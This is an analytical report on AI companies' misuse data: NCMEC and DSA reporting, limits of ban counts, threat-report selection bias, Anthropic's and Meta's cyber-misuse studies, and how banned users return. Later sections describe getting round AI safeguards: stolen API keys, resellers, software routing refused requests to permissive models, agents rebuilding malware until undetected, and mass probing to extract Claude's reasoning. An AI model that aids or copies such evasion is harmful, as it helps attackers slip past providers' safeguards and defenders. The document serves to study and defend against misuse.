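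Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* traces the confusion to a single box marked "Generative AI" on the form companies use to report to NCMEC. Companies tick it for a newly generated image, a known image in training data, a request that the model refused, or an attempt to upload a file. In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the box ticked, 380,000 of them from Amazon. The New York Times described a flood of AI-generated abuse images, and the press release for a Senate bill on keeping abuse material out of AI models repeated the claim. The misunderstanding lasted about six months, and Pfefferkorn doubts that anyone would have corrected it without Bloomberg's reporting.

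Amazon and NCMEC disagree about who should have prevented this. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that Amazon's reports would lack the details needed to act on them (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had only just learned about the false positives, that Amazon chose not to give details, and that the reports contained neither the file nor its hash. Pfefferkorn blames both organizations. NCMEC is redesigning its reporting system and said that Amazon's reports had improved considerably by early 2026.

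NCMEC's data also provide a rare check on how many AI-generated files companies fail to label. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had marked only about 11,000 files that way, although the reporting form has had a field for it since October 2023. The gap suggests that companies often don't know, or don't record, whether an abuse image came from an AI system. A developer would need that information to learn which safeguards failed. The gap doesn't measure what companies failed to detect, since they found and reported these files.

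### AI services under the Digital Services Act

AI companies have started to report in a common format under the DSA. Anthropic's first DSA report covers May to December 2025 and includes only the Claude.ai features that the law covers in the EU. Anthropic completed the Commission's templates but said their format is "not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

That complaint is reasonable, because the templates suit services where people publish things for others to see and the operator can hide, demote or delete a post. Most conversations with Claude have no audience, so Anthropic's main options for dealing with a bad one are to refuse the request or act against the account. The DSA report's limited scope also means that outsiders can't use it to check Anthropic's global ban count. Auditors were able to find contradictions in X's reporting because X had to account for the same decisions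 twice, whereas Anthropic's two sets of figures cover different features, places and months.

OpenAI's report has similar limits. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, its catalogue of custom chatbots, a developer forum and the first version of the video generator Sora. OpenAI counts removing an item and closing the account behind it as two actions. It also counts warnings to users under suspensions, so a reader can't tell how many people lost access and how many were only warned. When users report content, OpenAI records the violation they alleged, even if its reviewers found a different one or none. The company cautions that the data may not be comparable across services or periods.

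On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. According to Search Engine Journal, ChatGPT's search function averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of March, compared with a threshold of 45 million. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a hybrid service that counts as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web. The only other services in this category are Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

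OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties. The law firm Slaughter and May lists the main ones. OpenAI must assess systemic risks, including illegal content, harm to minors and to mental health, and threats to elections and public security. It must do this every year, and also before it introduces any function likely to affect those risks critically. It must reduce the risks it finds, submit to independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, publish a library of the advertisements it shows, and publish transparency reports every six months.

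The Commission has not settled whether OpenAI's new duties cover ChatGPT's chat function, so it is unclear how much of this will concern misuse. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the chat function, which most people use, doesn't necessarily search the web. They think it may still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If it doesn't, requests to write malware or fraudulent letters could fall largely outside the new duties, even though OpenAI says it learns from this kind of misuse.

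Disclosures from other search engines suggest that this kind of reporting will reveal little about misuse. Microsoft, for example, reported for Bing that authorities in EU countries had sent it 31 orders against illegal content, which it resolved in a median of nine hours. Such figures describe how a company responds to governments but don't measure how often people abuse its service. Access for researchers could be more valuable, since they could use a random sample of conversations to estimate the share that break the rules. But platforms' experience suggests that access will come slowly. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications from researchers, and the applicants had withdrawn six of them.

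### Proposals for fuller reports

*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a better way of reporting before most of these figures existed. It called for AI developers to publish regular reports in a fixed format while the industry was still young enough to change its habits. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, on which companies build many products. Social platforms' reports mostly follow three of the proposal's six principles and mostly don't follow the rest. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports have inherited roughly the same strengths and weaknesses.

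| Principle | Current practice at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Put the information in one place | Each company has a central page |
| Organise it under predictable headings | Both separate child safety from government requests |
| Give the context needed to interpret it | Anthropic gives no explanation for the eightfold rise in bans |
| Let someone other than the company decide what to include | Only the DSA reports do this |
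| Use the same indicators across companies | Anthropic publishes a total for bans and OpenAI doesn't |
| Explain how the company calculated each figure | OpenAI explains duplicates in its child-safety count; Anthropic changed its unit without comment |

On misuse, Bommasani and colleagues asked developers to report how often users break the rules, how accurately the company detects violations, and whether users can appeal. To measure how often users break the rules, they recommended that developers label a random sample, as social platforms do.

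Adoption has been slow. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), from the same research programme, repeated the advice to report on violations and appeals as platforms do. In the 2025 edition, the average company score fell from 58 to about 40 out of 100, and the number of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 14 to seven. OpenAI lost 14 points, and Anthropic, which did not submit a report, lost five.

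The drop exaggerates how much secrecy increased, because Wan and colleagues also made the test harder. They replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, made several others stricter and kept only nine unchanged, so a company could disclose exactly what it had a year earlier and still lose points. But some of the drop does reflect greater secrecy, since they also found companies that had stopped publishing information they used to share.

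The index also calls for less than the proposal did. One indicator measures whether a developer publishes statistics on how it enforces its usage policy, and another measures whether it discloses incidents of misuse. None calls for an estimate of the misuse the developer failed to catch, so a company could earn a perfect score without one. A more promising indicator calls for a representative, anonymised dataset that categorises users' queries. If the categories included violations, outsiders could use the dataset to estimate how common misuse is.

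### Prevalence and recall

The most important figures missing from AI companies' enforcement data are prevalence and recall. Without them, Anthropic's 11.4 million bans don't show how many offenders there were or how many it missed. Under the earlier assumptions about wrongful bans, between 10.2 and 11.4 million of the bans were correct. If Anthropic caught nine in ten offending accounts, there were about 12 million offenders. If it caught half, there were more than 20 million, and about half of them were still using Claude. A company that caught half would be learning from the offenders who were easier to catch.

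Prevalence is harder to estimate for a chatbot than for a social network. Facebook posts are often public, but a random sample of chatbot conversations would include people's medical worries and trade secrets, so a company would probably want software to do most of the labelling. Serious misuse may also be too rare for a simple random sample. If one conversation in 100,000 involves an attempt to break into someone's computer, a sample of 100,000 has a 37% chance of including no such attempts. Weighted sampling like Pinterest's would help with this.

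Recall is easier to test for particular kinds of abuse, because a company can start from violations it already knows about, as the researchers who bought fake Twitter accounts did. An AI company could let outside testers open accounts and attempt forbidden tasks using real offenders' methods, then publish how many of the accounts its monitoring flagged. This would measure recall only for the methods the testers thought of. But if the company repeated the test after each round of new safeguards, with methods its staff had not seen, the results would show whether its detection was improving, which a rising number of bans can't show.

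## AI companies' case reports and datasets on misuse

Ban counts don't show what the banned users were doing. AI companies describe a few of these users in threat reports, and Anthropic and Meta have also counted what larger groups of suspected offenders asked their models to do.

### How a case gets into a threat report

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024. By October 2025 it had described more than 40 abusive networks, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its case reports usually cover who the users were, how they behaved, what the model produced for them and what effect they had. Investigators start from what the users typed. A scammer and a student may both want a text translated or some code fixed, so a single request rarely proves misuse, and OpenAI looks for patterns of behaviour instead.

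Investigators at a social network mostly see what offenders publish, but an AI company can also see their drafts and internal paperwork. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had ChatGPT edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad. The reports pointed to hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI caught Russian operatives who had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses. Huo (2026) reported in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the updates revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

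OpenAI sees much less of what happens after the text leaves the chatbot. In a romance scam that it traced to Cambodia, the scammers' messages suggested they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), principal investigator Ben Nimmo described someone in China, probably working for a government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. OpenAI found no sign that its models had helped build the system and doesn't know whether anybody built it.

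Before a case becomes public, the company has to notice the users, gather enough evidence to describe them and decide that the case is worth publishing. Each step makes some offenders more likely to appear in published cases than others. An operator who uses ChatGPT to write reports to a boss is much easier to identify than one who occasionally asks it for a translation.

The number of known cases also depends on what investigators have learned to recognise. From around 2018, influence campaigns could use AI-generated faces as profile pictures, which defeated the usual check of searching for the original photo. Nimmo and his colleagues then noticed that the eyes were always in the same position, which made the fake accounts easy to catch. The number of known cases could have risen then even if no new campaign had started using these faces.

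The decision to publish a case matters most for anyone looking for trends. Anthropic picked notable and novel cases rather than typical ones for its September 2026 report. A method that was novel last year no longer qualifies, so a more advanced one takes its place. A series of reports on cases chosen this way will seem to show misuse becoming more advanced even if most offenders haven't changed their methods. OpenAI also publishes cases because they are unusual. In August 2026 it described a Russian campaign that had reached few people but was unusually elaborate, with a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia.

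Companies may also choose cases that bear on their own interests. OpenAI's June 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, is about two groups of accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI has a large stake in American debates about AI. That doesn't make the report wrong, but a reader can't infer from it that AI policy is a common subject of Chinese influence campaigns.

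The running totals are no better as a guide to trends in misuse. SAN's *OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 attempts at misuse by October 2024, and a year later OpenAI's total was more than 40. If both numbers count the same thing, OpenAI reported cases more slowly in the following year than in the first eight months, but that doesn't show that misuse declined.

### From assistance to orchestration

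For almost two years, OpenAI's main finding was that offenders used AI to speed up things they already did. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the campaigns' audiences. Nimmo said in a report carried by Michigan Public (2024) that the operators were mixing AI-generated and human content, and that AI did not solve their main problem, which was getting anyone to see it. In October 2025, OpenAI still found that offenders were fitting AI into their existing routines, and it had no evidence that its models had given hackers new capabilities.

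A month later Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that didn't fit this description. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes it in detail. Anthropic calls the operators GTG-1002 and believes a state sponsored them. They connected Claude Code, the company's tool for software work, to freely available programs for testing network security. Claude then looked for weaknesses, broke into systems, moved through networks and collected data. The campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

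Earlier hackers had mostly used chatbots as advisers, asking for a piece of code, running it themselves and coming back with the next question. GTG-1002 built scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. Claude could run a command and use the output to choose its next step. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Claude needed human input at only a few key moments. A person's time and attention therefore no longer limited each step of the attack.

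Google also saw a change that November, when its threat intelligence group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, put more emphasis on gains in productivity. By May, Google was describing a shift to the "industrial-scale application" of generative models. These reports draw on Google's work for companies that have been attacked as well as on misuse of its own model, Gemini. Google can therefore learn about attackers who never used its products, although victims who hire investigators are not a representative sample either.

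Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way of using a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, that it believes was developed with the help of AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. This is the first such case Google has found, but earlier ones may have gone undetected.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's approach had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In most of the cyber operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Anthropic linked one operation to Russian espionage. In that operation, AI agents checked whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. Another group, which included two undergraduates in China, targeted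 about 50 organisations.

Influence campaigns have changed less. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented director and employed local researchers who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to help fake leaked documents and recordings. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

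The Russian and Iranian campaigns were the first in the series that OpenAI considered high-impact. It rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian one 4 on a six-point scale, on which few others score above 1 or 2 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). Yet the company said both "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The most successful campaign in OpenAI's reports was thus fairly traditional, and most of the research centre's published work seems to have been original research by its human staff.

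In August 2026 Meta said that scammers were using AI at every stage of a scam but still struggled to automate their dealings with banks, such as setting up convincing companies to receive money and then laundering it. Meta had not yet seen offenders make extensive use of AI agents.

The shift towards orchestration is therefore best documented for hacking, where nearly every step takes place on a computer, whereas scammers still need bank accounts and propagandists need an audience. The kind of misuse a company sees also depends on its product. A company that sells a coding agent will see users trying to run attacks with it, while a company whose users mostly chat will see more requests for advice. This may explain some of the difference between Anthropic's reports and Meta's.

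### What one case can prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of misuse happens. GTG-1002, for example, showed that attackers were using AI to do more than edit emails. A case can also show defenders which steps an attacker took and where someone might have intervened.

Cases are most convincing when people outside the company have separate evidence. In 2025 OpenAI banned a group of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hackers already known to the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. Someone had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages from the email address used to register at least one of the accounts. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report attacked hotel guests through the hotels' Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had described the same method in July. The FBI had issued its own warning about a scam in which ChatGPT users posed as law firms that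 could recover stolen money.

It is harder to show how much difference the AI made. Anthropic looks at the speed, scale and depth of an operation to try to judge uplift, the extra harm a person can do with AI compared with other tools. But it can't observe the same attackers working without AI, so it has to rely on expert judgement.

Some cases allow a rough comparison. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. Later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead anyway, so the operators evidently didn't need ChatGPT. In another case, OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. Since all the posts were AI-generated, the use of AI can't explain the gap. OpenAI thinks it was probably due to the popularity of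 the accounts that posted them.

Even a large collection of cases can't show how common misuse is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to commit them. To know that ratio, OpenAI would have to know how often people use ChatGPT to commit scams without being detected. If it counted only the cases it had detected, and those were half of the total, the true ratio would be at most 1.5 to 1.

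### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

To look beyond single cases, Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. From the accounts Anthropic had investigated and banned, they kept only those with enough detail to show which methods the user had tried. The sample is a tiny fraction of all the accounts Anthropic banned in that time.

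The researchers summarized what each account's user did and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. The catalogue lists 14 tactics, which are attackers' goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and the techniques attackers use to achieve each one. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques, and the median account used 16 techniques.

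Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malware, and 84% used it for some form of defence evasion (avoiding detection). Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement (getting from one computer to others inside a network).

By contrast, AI carried out or coordinated most of the operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report. Attackers may have changed their habits, since the periods covered by the study and the report overlap by only a few months. But part of the difference must come from how the cases were selected, because the study includes many ordinary offenders whom Anthropic would have had no reason to feature as notable cases.

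Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution to the harm the user intended, and the actual or potential impact. Security teams often multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the whole score zero. Anthropic adds them, so a user with 30 for threat and 30 for the model's contribution would still score 60 if impact were 0 because nobody had found a victim.

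Addition makes sense for a company that wants to catch people before they have victims. It also means a high score doesn't show that an attack worked. Guru and colleagues say the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether it will succeed.

In the study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic takes this as evidence that AI is helping people carry out more sophisticated attacks more easily.

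The techniques changed much less than the jump in risk would suggest. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, and its use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while its use to develop attack tools fell by 12%. These changes suggest that attackers were using Claude later in their operations.

ATT&CK may not fully capture the change because it has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Researchers can use the catalogue to compare AI-assisted attacks with older ones, but not to record the behaviour that Anthropic considers most dangerous. MITRE and Anthropic are discussing how to add it.

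### Why the rise in risk is hard to interpret

Better detection could produce the whole increase. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk offenders use Claude in each half-year. In the first, Anthropic catches 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk offenders, so a third of its cases are higher-risk. It then learns to recognise dangerous behaviour, and in the second it catches 200 low-risk and 250 higher-risk offenders. The higher-risk share of its cases rises to 56%, although the offenders haven't changed.

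Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also say that Anthropic is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores. That is a sensible use of the results, but a follow-up study could then find another rise only because the classifiers catch more.

Choosing accounts for their detail creates a similar problem. Someone who has Claude Code work its way through a network leaves a much longer record of commands and results to map than someone who asks three questions about malware. The study therefore probably includes too many heavy users, and 80% of its accounts had misused Claude Code. If more of the offenders in the second half used Claude in ways that leave a long record, the average risk in the sample could rise faster than the average risk among all offenders.

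The risk score also depends partly on Anthropic's own safety classifiers. If the company retrains a classifier to rate the same conversation more severely, scores rise even if users' behaviour hasn't changed. Meta's estimates of nudity similarly rose after it retrained its reviewers. Scoring every account with one fixed version of the classifiers would remove this problem.

When Guru and colleagues removed the technical skill component from the score, the ranking of the 832 accounts hardly changed (the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.96). The ranking therefore depends little on how Anthropic rated users' skill. The test can't show whether Anthropic's classifiers became stricter during the year.

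The 33% and 56% are also shares of accounts above a cut-off. If many accounts score close to the cut-off, a small change in scores can move a lot of them across it. The average score in the study was 46.8. If scores in each half followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, raising the average by about 6 points would be enough to lift the share from 33% to 56%. The headline figure could therefore reflect a fairly modest change in what a typical offender did.

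Finally, the researchers treat each account as one actor, so they would count a group with 20 accounts as 20 actors. One malware developer in OpenAI's 2025 report used several accounts, and some of the criminals in Anthropic's September report used access keys stolen from the company's customers.

Some of the rise is probably real, because the move towards later stages of an attack appears in both the techniques and the risk scores, and it fits the cases Anthropic published afterwards. But the study can't show how large the real change was. It also can't support Anthropic's broader conclusion that the number of people using AI for attacks is growing, because a share of a selected sample can rise while the number of attackers falls.

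### Meta's month of flagged prompts

Meta has published a smaller dataset that seems to contradict Anthropic's. Meta analysed about a month of prompts to its assistant, Meta AI, that a classifier had flagged as risky. Nearly 92% involved exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). Only 1% involved evasion, whereas 84% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had sought help with it.

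| | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the percentages count | Prompts | Accounts |
| How they got into the data | A classifier flagged the prompt | Anthropic banned the account and had a detailed record of it |
| Period | About a month | A year |
| Product | Meta AI | Claude Code in 80% of accounts |
| Building attack tools | Nearly 92% (exploit development) | 67% (malware development) |
| Avoiding detection | 1% | 84% |

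The different units alone could account for the gap in evasion. Suppose that 1% of a hacker's prompts concern evasion and that each prompt is independent of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* prompts concerns evasion is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each prompt independently had a 1% chance of involving evasion, and every account in a group sent 185 prompts, evasion would appear in about 1% of the prompts and 84% of the accounts. Real prompts aren't independent, because someone who asks about evasion once will probably ask again, so the calculation shows only that both percentages can be right. In Anthropic's data, lateral movement similarly appears in 6.5% of accounts but makes up only 0.7% of observations.

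The two companies also define evasion differently. Meta's classifier screens for requests to get past antivirus software, frustrate analysis or disguise malicious code. ATT&CK lists 64 techniques under defence evasion, and Guru and colleagues found 32 of them in the accounts they studied. Some of what Anthropic counted as evasion may therefore fall outside Meta's category.

Meta's percentages depend heavily on what its classifier can detect. A classifier that caught nearly all requests for exploits and missed most requests for evasion would produce the same pattern even if users asked for both equally often. Meta warns that its data don't cover every kind of misuse and that what it sees depends on "where and how we look". Some of the flagged prompts may also have come from legitimate security researchers, who need many of the same tools as attackers. Anthropic, by contrast, had at least judged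 that every user in its study warranted a ban.

The users probably differed too. In a separate round of enforcement, Meta found that many offenders had little skill, and several relied on the model because they couldn't complete basic technical tasks themselves. People like this may ask a chatbot for a working exploit many times without ever getting far enough to need to hide one. Claude Code is more useful to people who already build software, and Anthropic selected accounts that had left a detailed record of their work.

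Both companies concluded that most of these users were still preparing attacks, and both have some evidence for it. Meta's evidence is the large number of requests for exploits, and Anthropic's is the small number of accounts that used Claude inside a victim's network. Meta also argued that few users had reached the point of deploying an attack, because requests for help with evasion were rare. But Anthropic's users often wanted help hiding their tools while they were still building them, so the rarity of these requests may be weak evidence of how close Meta's users were to attacking someone.

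## How banned users of AI services come back or move elsewhere

A person banned by an AI company can open a new account, switch to another company's model, use somebody else's access, or run an open-weight model that no company can take away. OpenAI and Anthropic have described examples of all four. They saw some of these moves directly and inferred others, because each company can see clearly only what happens on its own service.

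### New accounts

Stop News, a Russian influence operation that appears to be the work of a marketing company, returned to ChatGPT after a ban. OpenAI first wrote about the operation in October 2024, when it was producing articles and images for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning another set of accounts that were making content for the same operation, but it didn't say when those accounts appeared.

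The operators now rarely asked ChatGPT for images, which they had used heavily in 2024, and instead had it write scripts for short videos. An AI-generated newsreader presented some of the videos. It was apparently made with another company's software, though OpenAI could not confirm whose. The newsreader had appeared on TikTok by January 2025, so the operation was using other AI tools within about three months of OpenAI's first report.

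Like Doppelganger on Meta's platforms, Stop News survived enforcement but attracted only a small audience. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and the two channels with the newsreader had about 1,900 each. These low numbers can't be attributed to the ban. OpenAI had originally rated the operation's reach higher, largely because of apparent partnerships with British websites, but later research showed that the partnerships were probably fictional.

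Anthropic described a faster return in September 2026. The operator of an online platform was giving life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Some customers were virologists, and one project involved experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the platform's location. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks the operator was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through intermediaries that keep no record of conversations.

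That is roughly as fast as the DDoS-for-hire sites came back after police seized their addresses, though one operator's case isn't enough to establish a typical time. Some offenders prepare for bans. One person in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news, for example, rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects this person to try again and has built detection around their habits, but this is a prediction rather than an observed return.

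OpenAI also says, without giving a count, that large scam centres very often respond to disruption by changing some of their behaviour and starting again. Clues that text is AI-written lose their value once offenders hear about them. For example, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text after months of online discussion about whether they are a sign of AI writing.

### Several models in one operation

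A ban does less damage to an operation that already uses other AI providers. OpenAI warned in February 2026 that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work.

Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude alongside other providers' models to run more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the human workers who handled video calls, and an image-editing model made profile pictures. Anthropic learned enough about the other models to alert their providers. It doesn't say whether the apps kept running after it banned the studio.

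The developer of the platform for life scientists automated the switch between companies with a system that sent biology requests to more permissive models if Claude was likely to refuse them. Before each release, a test checked that such requests did not reach Claude. Anthropic could observe this because Claude wrote much of the code. The developer presented the code as a remedy for excessive refusals.

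Other reported moves between companies are less certain. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. After reading Anthropic's account of a different operation in 2025, OpenAI inferred that the same actor was behind both and cited them as an example of offenders moving between models. The two investigations don't establish whether the actor moved to Claude after the ban or had used both services all along. OpenAI also banned Chinese-speaking hackers who had asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but it doesn't know whether they did.

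### Stolen and resold access

Companies that build on Claude connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies which customer to bill. A thief who has the key can use Claude without an account of their own. According to Anthropic, the thief also benefits because the key can be resold, somebody else pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name.

One politically motivated hacker used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic observed this use directly but doesn't say it had banned any of these people beforehand. The cases therefore show how someone could get around a ban, but they don't show how often banned users do so.

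Stolen keys also make enforcement harder, because banning the account would punish the victim. If the company cancels the key instead, the thief can switch to another stolen key. A Russian-speaking criminal group obtained keys for several AI providers by breaking into one vendor's testing system, and the group's software switched to them automatically. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. It hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed. The keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

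People can also buy access from resellers instead of stealing it. One reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a single account, which exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies (servers that hide a user's location) that a banned group of accounts had also used. This suggests that a banned reseller had returned, although two resellers could have rented the same proxies. Closing such an account cuts off all its customers at once, but they can look for another reseller.

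Some resellers also supply accounts to others. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

Blocking whole countries has similar limits. OpenAI (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that used VPNs to disguise their location and reach ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so these users got past a restriction before they broke any other rule.

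### Open-weight models

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its warning, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Companies originally used such software to test their own defences. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers were combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

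The NCSC based its warning on incidents, so it has evidence that attackers use open-weight models. It did not report that they had switched to these models after a ban. Some may have chosen an open-weight model because it was cheaper, and others may never have tried ChatGPT or Claude. Victims can often see these attacks even though the model's developer can't. The NCSC found the current tools easy to detect and said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

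AI companies also have some evidence of users turning to other models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had ChatGPT edit status reports, which described AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the organisation's own computers. OpenAI inferred from the reports that a campaign against Japan's prime minister went ahead without its model, but it could not observe the use of the other models directly.

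In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform analyses its data with local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped the design work but did not affect the platform. By the time Anthropic banned a group of weapons engineers in Yemen, they had likewise built simulation software that runs offline, without Claude.

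These two cases differ from most abuse on social platforms such as Facebook, where deleting a post stops people there from seeing it. Software that someone obtained before an AI company banned them keeps working after the ban.

### Malware that AI rebuilds after detection

The Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware was responding to detection by security companies, not to enforcement by an AI provider. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for Russian state hackers. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

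Automation like this shortens the part of the attack-and-defence cycle in which the defence works. In the earlier example, abuse got through for 12 hours out of every 72, or 17% of the time, because the attacker needed 60 hours to get around each block. If AI agents cut the attacker's 60 hours to two, abuse gets through for 12 hours out of 14:

12 ÷ (12 + 2) = 86%

The defenders would have to detect and block each new version within 24 minutes to bring the share back down to 17%. Some of GTG-20006's malware also stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, so even a quick response might not have reached those computers.

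The hours are invented, because Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how many times the agents did it. Anthropic writes that capable attackers can now outpace traditional detection "at least in theory". *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, an official at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain in the short term for another reason. He argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. His argument supports the direction of Anthropic's claim but doesn't measure the speed.

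The advantage may also be narrower than it seems. Anthropic's warning is about static detection, which recognises known malware by its features. Agents can change those features easily, much as early phishers on Facebook changed their wording. Detection based on what an intruder has to do, such as copying a whole mailbox, should work for longer. The rebuilding also depended on access to Claude, so a ban would have interrupted it at least until the group connected another model. Anthropic doesn't say whether the group did so.

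### Copying a model's abilities

Some of the most persistent offenders are AI companies. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. It attributes such campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

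| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | No figure |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
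| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | More than 1,500 |

The account figures don't always cover the same period as the exchanges, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. The numbers and attributions come only from Anthropic, which competes with all seven companies.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts conducted nearly three million exchanges a day, so banning one account would have removed less than 0.03% of the traffic on average. Anthropic banned the whole first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool it already had. Anthropic doesn't say how long the switch took.

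The companies also studied Anthropic's defences. They particularly wanted the reasoning that Claude produces before it answers, which Anthropic tries to protect because it is valuable for training other models. One company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting this reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected the vast majority, but the company used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Even if the safeguards had failed only once in 1,000 attempts, the company would have found about 12 working techniques. Offenders can therefore also learn from a released model, and they can run experiments instead of waiting for an incident.

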